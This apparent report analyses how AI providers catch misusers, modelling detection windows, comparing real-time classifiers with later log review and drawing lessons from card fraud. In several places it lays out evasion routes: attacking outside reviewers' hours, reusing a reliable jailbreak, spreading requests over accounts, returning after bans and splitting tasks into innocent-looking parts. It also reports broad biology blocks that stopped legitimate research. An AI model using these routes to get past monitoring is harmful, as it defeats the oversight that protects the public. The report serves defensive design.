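Attackers also vary widely around an average of 240 answers. Half get fewer than about 167, and one in a hundred gets more than about 1,100. If the average is 19, an attacker who needs five answers will probably succeed, but one who needs 100 will almost certainly fail.

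### When the stopping rate changes over time

The same approach works if the chance of being stopped changes from one answer to the next. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) models an intruder who needs to complete a certain number of steps within a window of random length. The intruder succeeds if the window is long enough for that many steps. The probability of this is the product of each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The constant-rate formula is the special case in which all these probabilities are equal.

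Real detection times fit a constant rate poorly. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, collected discovery times from a public database of security breaches. In the 150 hacking and malware incidents with an exact figure, discovery took between ten hours and six years, with an average of 198 days. Victims discovered 23 per cent of these intrusions within 20 days, whereas a constant rate with the same average would predict 10 per cent. A few very late discoveries raised the average.

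Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, found the same pattern in how long phishing sites stayed up after being reported. The average was 62 hours and the median was 20. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, fitted the data well. If an AI provider's exposure windows followed a lognormal distribution with the same average and median, the constant-rate formula would give results that were too high in some cases and too low in others.

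| Time the attacker needs | Chance of success, lognormal windows | Chance of success, constant rate with the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 68% | 85% |
| 3 days | 20% | 31% |
| 2 weeks | 3% | 0.4% |

Assuming a constant detection rate overstates how often fast attackers succeed and greatly understates how often patient ones do. An account that has survived for a week is probably hard for the provider to detect, so it is less likely than a new account to be caught the next day. The few cases that take a long time to detect can also do much of the harm. Moore and Clayton estimated that a phishing site tricked 18 people on its first day and 8 on each later day, so a site that lasted two weeks would have had about 122 victims.

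Office hours change the rate more predictably. Farhang and Grossklags describe an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked a plane in February 2014 and landed it in Geneva at 6.02 on a Monday morning. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8.00 on weekdays, during lunch or at weekends.

When the enforcement rate varies, the chance of avoiding enforcement is e to the power of minus the rate summed over the attack. Suppose that a provider's reviewers work from nine to five on weekdays and stop attackers at a rate of 0.175 per working hour, an average of one per 24 hours over the whole week. An attacker who needs ten hours and starts at nine on Monday faces eight working hours and succeeds 25 per cent of the time. One who starts at five on Friday always succeeds, and could collect 640 answers by Monday morning at ten an hour. The constant-rate formula gives 66 per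 cent for both. A provider should therefore use the attacker's best starting time in its calculation, because attackers can choose when to start.

### Attackers whom the system never catches

If a share u of attackers is undetectable, the overall chance of success is

u + (1 − u) × (chance for a detectable attacker).

If u is 10 per cent, the attacker gets ten answers an hour and the mean window is one hour, the result is 10.007 per cent. Making detection ten times faster would remove only the 0.007 percentage points. The expected number of answers is even worse, because an undetectable attacker can keep collecting them for as long as they like.

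Less extreme differences between attackers also matter. The formula (1 − d)^k treats each request as an independent chance to stop the attacker, but a jailbreak that has got past a classifier once will probably get past it again. The table compares three groups of attackers who need 100 answers. In each group, the average chance of being stopped on the first request is 5 per cent.

| Chance of a stop per request | Share of attackers who get 100 answers |
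|---|---|
| 5% for everyone | 0.6% |
| 9% for half, 1% for the other half | 18% |
| 10% for half, 0% for the other half | 50% |

A provider could underestimate the risk by a factor of 30 or more if it averages d across many different jailbreaks and then raises 1 − d to the power of 100. It should instead calculate the chance of success for each jailbreak and then average the results. Statistical tests that add up weak evidence over several requests can make later requests more likely to trigger a stop.

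Physical security has a similar difficulty. In later work on EASI, Sandia National Laboratories replaced fixed detection probabilities and delays with distributions. It also separated random variation, such as in how long a door holds, from ignorance of the intruder's equipment, training and knowledge of the site. In a long AI attack, random variation tends to average out over 100 requests, while a mistake about the attacker's jailbreak affects all of them.

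### Attackers who adapt

So far the attacker's speed has been fixed, but attackers can choose it. If detection depends only on time, they should go as fast as possible. If speed looks suspicious, they may do better to slow down. *PowerAlert* (2017) simulated this contest for a system that checks a computer for tampering by measuring its power consumption. Against a checker with a fixed strategy, an attacker who acted less often was less likely to be detected. As the checker became faster, the attacker had to choose between accepting a higher risk of detection and staying inactive for longer.

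An invented rule for an AI service shows how such a choice works out. Let enforcement arrive at a rate of

h = 1/24 + q²/2,400,

so that the risk per hour rises steeply with speed. An attacker who needs 100 answers then has a 1.6 per cent chance at one answer an hour, because the attack takes so long, and also 1.6 per cent at 100 an hour, because it attracts so much attention. At ten an hour, the chance is 44 per cent. A provider that tested its defences only against very slow and very fast scripts would conclude that they were excellent.

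Attackers can also try to avoid takedown by changing a site's address or appearance. Moore and Clayton found that one gang, which spread its phishing sites over pools of addresses and domain names, kept them up for 95 hours on average. A newer technique using hundreds of hijacked machines raised that to 196 hours. Lee and colleagues found that phishing pages that changed their appearance more than 100 times lasted a median of 17 days, compared with less than two hours for pages that barely changed. This is partly because a page that stays up longer has more time to change.

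The simplest adaptation is to return after a ban, which invalidates some of the most reassuring figures above. Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks*, look for guarantees against attackers who have limited time but may keep trying. They want the chance of reaching objective k to be at most a polynomial in the time available, multiplied by a term that shrinks faster than any inverse power of k. The per-request formula could give such a guarantee if every ban erased all of the attacker's progress. In T hours the attacker could begin at most about qT runs, each with a (1 − d)^k chance of success, so the total chance would be at most about qT(1 − d)^k.

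But a banned misuser keeps the answers already obtained. With d at 5 per cent, an attacker who needs 100 answers and can always open another account gets them after about five bans on average. If enforcement is time-based, with a mean window of one hour, and the attacker gets ten answers an hour, it takes about ten bans. The success rates of 0.6 and 0.007 per cent therefore apply to a single account. They apply to the person behind it only if the provider can link the accounts or learn enough from each attempt to stop the next one sooner. Valizadeh and van Dijk likewise express what a defender needs in terms of a "learning rate".

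### Attacks with several stages

An attacker may have several ways to reach a goal, each of which may take several steps. Security analysts draw such attacks as trees, with the goal at the top and the steps at the ends of the branches. Branches meet at an OR gate if the attacker needs only one of them, for instance a jailbreak or a model without safeguards, and at an AND gate if the attacker needs all of them, for instance malicious code and a way to deliver it.

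Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*, added time and defensive actions to these trees. Each step takes a random time with a constant completion rate, which the analyst calculates from the chance c that the step succeeds within a given time t:

rate = −ln(1 − c)/t.

A step with a 25 per cent chance of success within ten hours has a success rate of about 0.029 per hour and takes about 35 hours on average. A countermeasure works only after detection and then mitigation have finished, and each has its own rate.

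Splitting the exposure window into two stages changes the odds even if its average length stays the same. In the invented case, D is 16 hours and R is 8. If these are the averages of two independent random times with constant rates, the chance that their sum exceeds ten hours is 78 per cent. A single random stage with a constant rate and the same 24-hour average gives 66 per cent. The two-stage figure is higher because a two-stage response rarely finishes very early, and only an early finish stops a fast attacker. A provider that knows only its average W and uses the simple formula will therefore underestimate how often such attackers succeed.

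Kumar and colleagues applied their method to an attack by a malicious insider and tracked the probability of success over time. Detection and mitigation delayed the attack considerably, but the insider always succeeded given enough time, partly because a step with a constant completion rate is mathematically certain to finish eventually. Real attackers may give up or run out of money, so the results are more informative about the first hours of an attack than about much later times.

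### When to check

Harm that continues for as long as an attacker has access doesn't fit a race with a finishing line, so Farhang and Grossklags treat time-based security as a repeated game in which two players fight for control of a system. The attacker launches an attack every A days, and each attack takes P days (the protection time) to succeed. The defender checks the system every C days. If a check finds a completed attack, the defender needs D days to detect it and R days to reset the system to a safe state. Each move reduces the payoff of the player who makes it. D is counted from the check, whereas an AI provider's detection time would also include the wait for the check.

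If the defender checks often enough to find each attack well before the next one, the share of time for which the defender is in control is

(A − C/2 − D − R)/A.

The term C/2 is the average wait for the next check. P has dropped out, so stronger protection gains the defender nothing as long as checks remain this frequent. If checks are very rare, the share is

(A/2 + P)/C,

and now D and R have dropped out. Between these extremes, all three times matter.

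Suppose, for illustration, that attacks come every 30 days, P is three days, D is two and R is one. A defender who checks every ten days is in control 73 per cent of the time, and cutting D + R from three days to one raises that to 80 per cent. A defender who checks every 60 days is in control only 30 per cent of the time. Quicker detection and resetting would not increase that share, but doubling P would raise it to 35 per cent. An AI provider that reads its logs in batches is in a similar position, so it should find out how long suspicious conversations wait for the next batch before it pays for faster investigators.

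Frequent checks may not be worth their cost, though. In an example from Farhang and Grossklags, a check costs the defender ten times as much as an attack costs the attacker. When the attacker moves about every 15 days and the defender checks about every 29, neither can gain by changing only their own timing. By the formula for rare checks, the defender is then in control about 36 per cent of the time.

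In the game, both players move on regular schedules, with fixed times for P, D and R, and attacks that the defender never detects are left out. The game is also pessimistic for AI services, because the defender can't detect an attack until it has succeeded, whereas a provider can often recognise misuse from the first few requests.

Finding numbers to put into the equations is harder than solving them. Of the 1,795 hacking and malware incidents that Farhang and Grossklags examined, only five had an exact record of how long the attackers took to steal data. Four of those also had an exact discovery time. In all four, the attackers stole the data between three days and ten months before the incident was discovered.

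## What does real-time blocking stop that later log review cannot?

Real-time blocking can stop an attacker from receiving a harmful answer. Log review begins after the answer has arrived, so it can prevent only what the attacker would ask or do next. But log review draws on far more evidence, which is why large providers use both methods on the same traffic.

### One request through both systems

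If a user asks Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 for help with one step in making a dangerous virus, the system that Cunningham and colleagues developed for the model checks the prompt and then the unfinished answer. It judges the two together because an answer can look harmless without the question.

The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the model already computes as it chooses each word. On a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word or part of a word, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages the probe's recent scores so that one odd word doesn't trigger the second check. If the average is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange and the system combines the two scores. If the combined score is also too high, the system stops the answer.

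If a check stops an answer while it is being displayed, the user may already have read the first few lines. A provider can prevent this by holding back the whole answer until the check finishes, as OpenAI sometimes does, but then honest users have to wait too. OpenAI also has a two-stage check for biology. Its first stage only decides whether an exchange concerns biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage already looks for attempts to get harmful answers. When the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is triggered, the less capable Opus 5 answers the question instead.

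If no real-time check blocks the response, the user gets the full answer and review starts afterward. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a step Anthropic recently added, in which an automatic instruction after each response prompts Claude to report whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look. This takes little extra computation because the conversation is still in the computer's working memory. Classifiers that need more computation can examine stored conversations in batches, and reviewers read the most worrying ones and decide whether to act against the account.

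"Later" review can therefore happen within a few seconds. If a provider suspended accounts based on these assessments alone, many attackers would get only one answer before losing access. In the invented case, most of the hours-long delay came from waiting for a human reviewer. Providers keep human review because automated flags are so often wrong.

### What a false alarm costs

On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. It also flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations. If 1,000 of every million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

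A provider that blocked users on this evidence would turn away nearly 10,000 honest people to stop 780 misusers. The same flags are valuable for choosing which conversations reviewers should read. Anthropic has used self-assessment since June 2026 and found large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed. But at five minutes each, reading all 10,770 flagged conversations would take about 900 hours, so a misuser with a low priority score could stay active for a long time before being banned.

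Real-time blocking needs a much lower rate of false alarms than later log review does. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' probe passed about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges to a second stage for a closer look, and the full system would have refused five. The first stage can flag many harmless exchanges because a false alarm there only uses some computing time.

A real-time check also has to keep pace with the model's output. Anthropic noted in 2025 that the classifiers it runs afterward can outperform its real-time ones because they don't have the same limits on delay and computing power.

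Anthropic accepts many more false alarms for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the hacking classifier blocks anyway. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier tends to reach only low-risk material. After Amazon researchers reported one such technique, Anthropic trained a classifier that stops it more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts ordinary coding more often. Anthropic again chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking. It reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5 has. It also reports no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

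### What 1,700 hours of attacks showed

Cunningham and colleagues tested their real-time system by paying people to attack it. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one method of attack got answers to at least six of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. They tested three other designs the same way, including the previous generation, which checked prompts and answers separately.

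| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 |

The last design uses about a fortieth as much compute as the second. In roughly 1,736 hours of attacks, one participant found a high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

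The reduction in computation is clearer than the gain in security. If the new system were no more secure than the previous generation, testers would have been expected to find between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The attackers, questions and rewards also varied between rounds. No paid participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier design, but experts outside the reward programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The results support the claim that breaking the new system takes skill and days of work, but they can't show that nobody will break it.

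### Three misses in a thousand

Before Anthropic released its first models with these protections in 2025, it applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions to create about 10,000 test cases. Its classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of them. They blocked 98.3 per cent of a harder set, made up of attacks that had drawn detailed answers from a model in earlier testing.

A persistent user can keep asking with either figure, even though a provider might reasonably call both excellent. The table assumes that the attacker from the invented case sends 30 requests an hour, that each request has the same independent chance of getting through, and that every request that gets through brings a useful answer. It uses 24 answers, the low estimate of k.

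| Requests blocked | Requests needed for 24 answers | Time needed | Answers in the first 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 8,000 | 11 days | about 2 |
| 98.3% | about 1,400 | 2 days | about 12 |
| None | 24 | 48 minutes | 720 |

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time treats the eight-thousandth attempt like the first. A reviewer of the account's history would find thousands of blocked requests on the same subject, and could have closed the account on the first day. In the formula N = qW, real-time blocking lowers q and log review shortens W. A ban after 24 hours alone would give the attacker 720 answers, and blocking alone would give two dozen within 11 days at most. With both, the attacker gets only 2 or 12 answers.

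The calculation is too favourable to the provider in one way, because a jailbreak that works once will probably work again. An attacker with a reliable jailbreak would have few requests blocked, so reviewers would have to recognise the misuse from the answers themselves. A slower, stronger classifier has a better chance of doing that than the one the attacker has already beaten.

This fits how Anthropic divided the work in 2025. It intended its real-time classifiers to block the information an attacker would need. The company planned to use later monitoring to find jailbreaks people were using and estimate how often they discovered new ones, so that it could repair the classifiers.

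Log review can't replace blocking when one or two answers are enough for serious harm. Blocking also limits the damage during a slow investigation, as when it confined the bird-flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models.

### When there is nothing to review

Zero data retention leaves reviewers with no conversations to read. The platform for virus researchers used it to hide what its customers were asking. But banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want it, because laws or professional duties restrict who may see their records.

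In the example above, an attacker whose requests fail 99.7 per cent of the time could then continue for the full 11 days. A provider could expose this attacker by counting blocked requests, which doesn't require storing any text. An attacker with a reliable jailbreak triggers few blocks, so the count wouldn't expose them.

Anthropic decided in June 2026 that this was too great a risk for its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it now keeps prompts and answers from Fable, Mythos and any later models of similar ability for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in some cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded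 in a log they can't alter.

Keeping logs for thirty days is enough for most daily or weekly reviews but too short to cover a long project. If investigators first notice a misuser on day 45, and no earlier flag preserved the records, they can read back only to day 15.

Many regulated companies found even this policy hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise from September 2026. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of them. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. According to The Stack, OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

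The arrangement should work well against a thief using a stolen API key, because the customer is a victim and wants the activity to stop. It is much weaker if the customer is the misuser, because the warning would go to them. Even with an honest customer, detection time depends on how quickly the customer's security team reads its alerts, which the provider can't control and may not be able to measure.

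The new system is still reaching customers in phases. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible companies temporary zero data retention for their internal applications. The exemption covers even Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026 that Anthropic thought too risky to run without stored records. The real-time classifiers still apply to this traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse.

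### When the words don't settle the question

Real-time blocking and later log review both depend on telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In biology, the same request can come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. Anthropic describes one researcher who used Claude to catalogue animal venoms and build software for improving the molecules in the catalogue. The stated aim was new painkillers, but the catalogue also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins under a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

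Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through, as its designers intended. They had built it to keep novices from making known weapons, but these users were experts studying new compounds. To block their work, the classifier would also have had to block much ordinary drug research.

Reviewers could see things the classifier could not, such as the state funding and the request for vagueness. This raised suspicion but did not establish what the researchers wanted. Anthropic says it does not assert that they intended harm, and it banned them for using Claude from countries where it offers no service. If they had been in a supported country, even weeks of conversation might not have justified a ban.

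Anthropic concluded from such cases that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in highly technical dual-use fields. It now considers trusted-user programmes the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. Anthropic reasons similarly about hacking. A security firm testing a client's defences does much the same things as a criminal hacker, but with the client's permission. Anthropic intends to block this work on Fable 5 for everyone until it can reliably check who is doing it and with whose permission.

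Blocks that apply to everyone also disrupt a lot of legitimate work. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these interruptions by about 85 per cent, mostly for everyday health and study questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards also cut Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93 per cent to 56 per cent. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* likewise admits that the company's standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work.

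Vetted access replaces some guesswork about requests with checks on the people who send them. OpenAI asks biology applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks, and each higher level has stricter requirements. Individuals can apply only for the lowest. In return for fewer blocks, members must by default accept data retention and human review of automated flags.

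Vetting also makes a ban harder to evade. Someone banned from an ordinary account may need only a new email address to return, whereas a vetted user would need a new organisation that could pass the checks. Investigators would know who the user was, and in the bird-flu case they did not.

But vetting an organisation doesn't establish who is using its account. A thief who steals a vetted customer's key gets a model with fewer blocks than the public has. Anthropic therefore makes API keys at the lowest level expire every seven days, and members must stop using them by 15 December 2026. The ShinyHunters attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have ended that access after a week at most, unless the attacker could steal the replacement key.

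Scientists can also work for a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. They could have passed an identity check and truthfully described their purpose as they understood it. A provider therefore has to judge the institution and its government as well as the individual. In its access programme for hacking work, Anthropic considers whom the work ultimately serves and whether anyone could compel an organisation to share its access. Such rules will exclude some scientists and security experts because of where they work, regardless of their intentions.

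Vetting is safest when the provider keeps monitoring the people it has approved. Anthropic makes a temporary exception here too, by letting companies with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos join the hacking programme without having their conversations stored. These companies face fewer real-time blocks and there are no logs to review, so Anthropic has few ways left to discover a vetting mistake.

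## How do payment cards divide fraud control between authorisation and chargeback?

Banks check card payments both before and after approving them, much as AI providers check answers. But a bank customer can also dispute a payment weeks later and get the money back, a remedy that AI providers lack. This affects how much fraud a bank can tolerate missing at first.

### One payment, from request to refund

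Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy €200 headphones online. The shop sends an authorisation request through a card network, such as Visa, to the issuer, the bank that supplied the card. The issuer estimates the risk of fraud and approves or declines the payment. This check has to run within a hundred milliseconds, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022). If the issuer approves, the shop sends the headphones, and settlement moves the money to the shop's bank, usually within a few days.

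Weeks later, the cardholder notices the payment and disputes it. The issuer refunds the cardholder and can start a chargeback, which takes the €200 back from the shop through the shop's bank. EU law gives cardholders up to 13 months to report a payment they did not authorise. Visa and Mastercard generally give the issuer 120 days to start a chargeback for fraud.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the checks in more detail, based on a system that a payments company uses daily. The first checks cover the PIN, the number of attempts, the balance and the spending limit. Simple rules then block payments that are almost certainly fraudulent, without using the cardholder's history. The system compares a payment with the cardholder's usual spending and locations only after approving it. A trained model and expert-written rules each score the payment.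 Investigators call cardholders about the riskiest payments and block the card if they confirm fraud.

Banks have the least information when they check a payment in real time, and they set the check to avoid declining honest customers, so it misses much of the fraud. Nguyen and colleagues measured the exposure window W, the time a real system took to block a card after the first fraudulent payment. The system blocked 1 per cent of the cards within an hour and 30 per cent within a day. It took up to a week or ten days to block most of the rest.

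Within a day of the first fraud, about 70 per cent of the cards had at least three more payments, though some of these may have been the cardholder's own. Nguyen and colleagues used such later payments to help judge whether a suspicious one was fraudulent. For example, a first purchase abroad looks suspicious, but several more in the same area suggest that the cardholder is travelling. Their model, which used payments both before and after the suspicious one, detected fraud better than a similar model that used only earlier payments. An AI reviewer can similarly learn from what a user asks next, but only by letting the user continue.

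### Card testing and velocity rules

Criminals often have long lists of card numbers and don't know which ones still work. In a card-testing attack, a script tries each number on a small purchase, and the criminal sells the working numbers or uses them for larger purchases. Banks and shops respond with velocity rules, which limit the number of attempts per card, device, merchant or other category in a given time.

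How well a limit on payment attempts works depends on what it counts. Suppose a script tries 5,000 card numbers an hour at one online shop, and 2 per cent work. Without any limit, it finds 100 usable cards an hour. A limit of three attempts per card never takes effect, because the script tries each number only once. A limit of ten attempts an hour per device stops a script on one computer almost at once, but a criminal with 500 hijacked machines can make all 5,000 attempts without exceeding it. If the shop stops taking payments after 100 declines in an hour, the attack ends after about 102 attempts, or a little over a minute, and the script finds only two usable cards.

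The shop then has to turn away honest customers as well, or ask them for more proof of identity, and the criminal can move to another shop. A payment company that serves many shops can count attempts across all of them. An AI provider has the same difficulty as a single shop when an attacker spreads requests over many accounts, because each account may stay under its limit.

A card tester makes a small purchase to learn whether the card works, and refunding the purchase does not take that information away. But the issuer can make the information useless by cancelling the card. An AI provider can similarly cancel a stolen API key or patch a jailbreak, but it cannot make instructions for a weapon useless once someone has them.

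### Learning from last month's fraud

A fraud model learns from past payments labelled "fraud" or "genuine". *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) describes the chargeback as one of the most common labels in online shopping. A chargeback arrives late because the cardholder has to notice the payment and then dispute it. A model trained on chargebacks therefore has few labelled examples of the newest kinds of fraud to learn from.

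Investigators label payments sooner, but only the few they check. The bank waits, often for about a month, and then treats the rest as genuine unless someone has disputed them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how best to combine the two sources of labels, using more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders between 2013 and 2015, of which about 0.2 per cent were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week, then measured how many of the 100 cards had really been used for fraud. The results below are for the larger of their two datasets.

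| What the model learned from | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked |
|---|---|
| Labels at least a week old | 25 |
| Those labels and investigators' recent findings, mixed together | 25 |
| Every label from the past week (impossible in practice) | 30 |
| Investigators' findings alone | 32 |
| Two separate models, one for each source, with their scores averaged | 37 |

Adding the investigators' findings to the older labels did not improve detection, because the findings were so few. Training a separate model on the findings, and weighting it equally with the model trained on older labels, raised the number of fraudulent cards found from 25 to 37 with no extra investigators. Even a model trained on every label from the past week did worse than this combination. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that investigators' findings concern the riskiest payments, which are the ones the model has to rank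 correctly.

The same narrow focus made the model trained only on findings the worst at ranking all payments by risk. An AI provider could therefore use reviewers' recent decisions to choose which accounts to review next, but it should not train a classifier for all its traffic on those decisions alone.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that declined payments never get labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, because nobody can dispute a payment that did not happen. The bank therefore can't easily learn which of its refusals were mistakes. One remedy is to seek labels for a random sample of cases.

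AI providers need random samples even more than banks do, because a conversation that draws no complaint may still have led to harm. Cardholders get a statement that lists every payment and have a financial reason to read it, but nobody gets a list of what other people have done with an AI model. A provider that never checked unflagged conversations would train its classifiers to keep missing the same kinds of misuse.

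A refund can also be so easy to get that nobody establishes whether the payment was fraudulent. In Europe, people who pay by direct debit can usually get their money back within eight weeks without giving a reason. Banks do not have to find out whether fraud was the cause, so some fraud never enters the statistics. An AI provider that closed suspicious accounts automatically, without recording how they had been used, would similarly have incomplete data on misuse.

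### Later detection does not always mean larger losses

*FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a fraud detector protects some customers better than others. The study inserted invented fraudulent purchases into real purchase histories from an online shop, dating from 2010 to 2012, to see how soon the detector flagged them. It measured detection time in purchases, from zero if the detector flagged the fraud at once to ten if it never did.

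| Simulated attacker | Victims | Fraud undetected | Average detection time | Average stolen per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes random purchases | Chosen at random | 24% | 2.40 | €215 |
| Makes random purchases | Poorly protected | 38% | 4.92 | €574 |
| Tries to delay detection | Chosen at random | 93% | 9.21 | €2,532 |
| Tries to steal the most | Chosen at random | 87% | 7.18 | €2,747 |

The first attacker doubled the detection time and stole 2.7 times as much by choosing poorly protected customers. The detector had not changed, so its average performance on random customers would have been a poor guide to what this attacker could do. A bank could predict which accounts its detector protects worst, as the attacker did, and ask for more proof of identity on them.

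In the last two rows, the attacker whom the detector caught sooner stole more. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may have to make smaller purchases. Similarly, an AI provider that judged its defences only by detection time could focus on a slow, minor misuser while a faster one did more harm.

The exact figures are weak evidence about today's banks, because Doytshman and colleagues simulated all the fraud and their detectors used only a few facts about each purchase, such as its amount, time and category.

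### Who pays for the fraud that gets through

Card fraud is small compared with card spending. Fraud on cards issued in the European Economic Area came to €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033 per cent of the money spent, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EBA and ECB, the European Union's banking regulator and central bank. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* gives a rate of 0.176 per cent in 2023 for debit cards from large American issuers. In Britain, card fraud cost £594.9 million in 2025. Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) attributes £423.5 million of that to payments where the merchant never saw the card.

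Chargebacks seldom recover money from the thief, so they mostly determine which honest party bears the loss. Banks in the European Economic Area reported €1.33 billion in losses from card fraud in 2024, about as much as the value of the fraud, although some of those losses may come from fraud in earlier periods. On the American debit cards, merchants bore 49.9 per cent of the losses, issuers 28.3 per cent and cardholders 21.8 per cent. Merchants' share was 65.1 per cent when they had not seen the card.

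This division affects how many payments an issuer declines. Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, L the issuer's loss if it approves a fraudulent payment and C its cost if it declines an honest one. Declining is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C/(L + C).

Suppose that turning away an honest customer costs the issuer €10. If the issuer bore the whole loss on the €200 headphones, it should decline any payment with more than a 4.8 per cent chance of fraud. If it bears only 28.3 per cent of the loss, or about €57, the threshold rises to 15 per cent. It would then approve a payment with a 10 per cent chance of fraud, even though declining it would cost all parties less in total.

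Now suppose that a harmful AI answer would do €10 million of damage. If a mistaken refusal costs the same as before, the provider should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of leading to that damage. But if other people bear all the damage, L is zero for the provider, and under the formula it has no financial reason to block anything. Providers have other reasons to block requests, including their reputation, the law and their own concern about harm, and a court might hold a provider liable years later. But there is no routine process for valuing the damage from a harmful answer and charging it to somebody who could have prevented it, as a chargeback does with a fraudulent purchase.

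Refunds don't fully protect customers even in the card system. Cardholders bore under 2 per cent of American debit card fraud losses in 2011 and nearly 22 per cent in 2023. Part of that increase reflects heavy fraud on prepaid cards, whose holders bear most of the losses. But Hayashi (2026) of the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, excluded prepaid cards in a briefing on the same data and still found that cardholders were losing a growing share of their spending to fraud.

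Bank transfers are in some ways a closer comparison for AI misuse than cards. Criminals often trick the victim into sending the money, and banks may then treat the payment as authorised. In 2024, customers in the European Economic Area bore about 85 per cent of the losses from transfer fraud, compared with 38 per cent for card fraud. The EBA and ECB conclude that customers need better protection.

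### What an AI provider can copy

An AI provider can copy the order of the checks, as large providers already do, and use investigators' findings to improve them. It can also copy the option of asking for more proof instead of approving or declining. European rules require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, for many online payments. The fraud rate on card payments to places outside the European Economic Area, where this requirement may not apply, was about 17 times the rate on domestic ones. Cross-border payments are probably riskier for other reasons too, so the extra proof probably explains only part of the difference.

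How much misuse an AI provider can let through at first depends on the harm. For AI-assisted fraud, tolerating some misuse at first, as the card system does, is partly justified, since a victim who paid by card may get a refund whether or not the provider finds the fraudster. A card's spending limit also caps the loss, however late the bank blocks the card. Dangerous knowledge has neither safeguard, and a provider cannot take back the answers it has given. If an AI provider took as long to stop misusers as the banks took to block cards, about 70 per cent of misusers would still be active after a day.

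## When does a series of harmless-looking requests become detectable?

An AI misuser can make a harmful task harder to detect by splitting it into parts that each look innocent, which researchers call decomposition. They request the parts separately, in one long conversation or across several sessions, accounts or companies' models, and combine the answers outside the provider's service. A classifier that judges one message at a time may find nothing to block. Counting requests can also be less useful than it is against a card-testing script, which makes thousands of similar attempts.

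The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used a series of harmless-looking requests. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), the attackers targeted about thirty victims with a program that divided the work into small tasks resembling defensive security, such as mapping a system or checking login details. Anthropic recognised the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. This is an example of risk aggregation, which means judging a whole session, account or group of accounts instead of one message. The evidence takes time to build up, so the attacker may get some useful answers before being detected.

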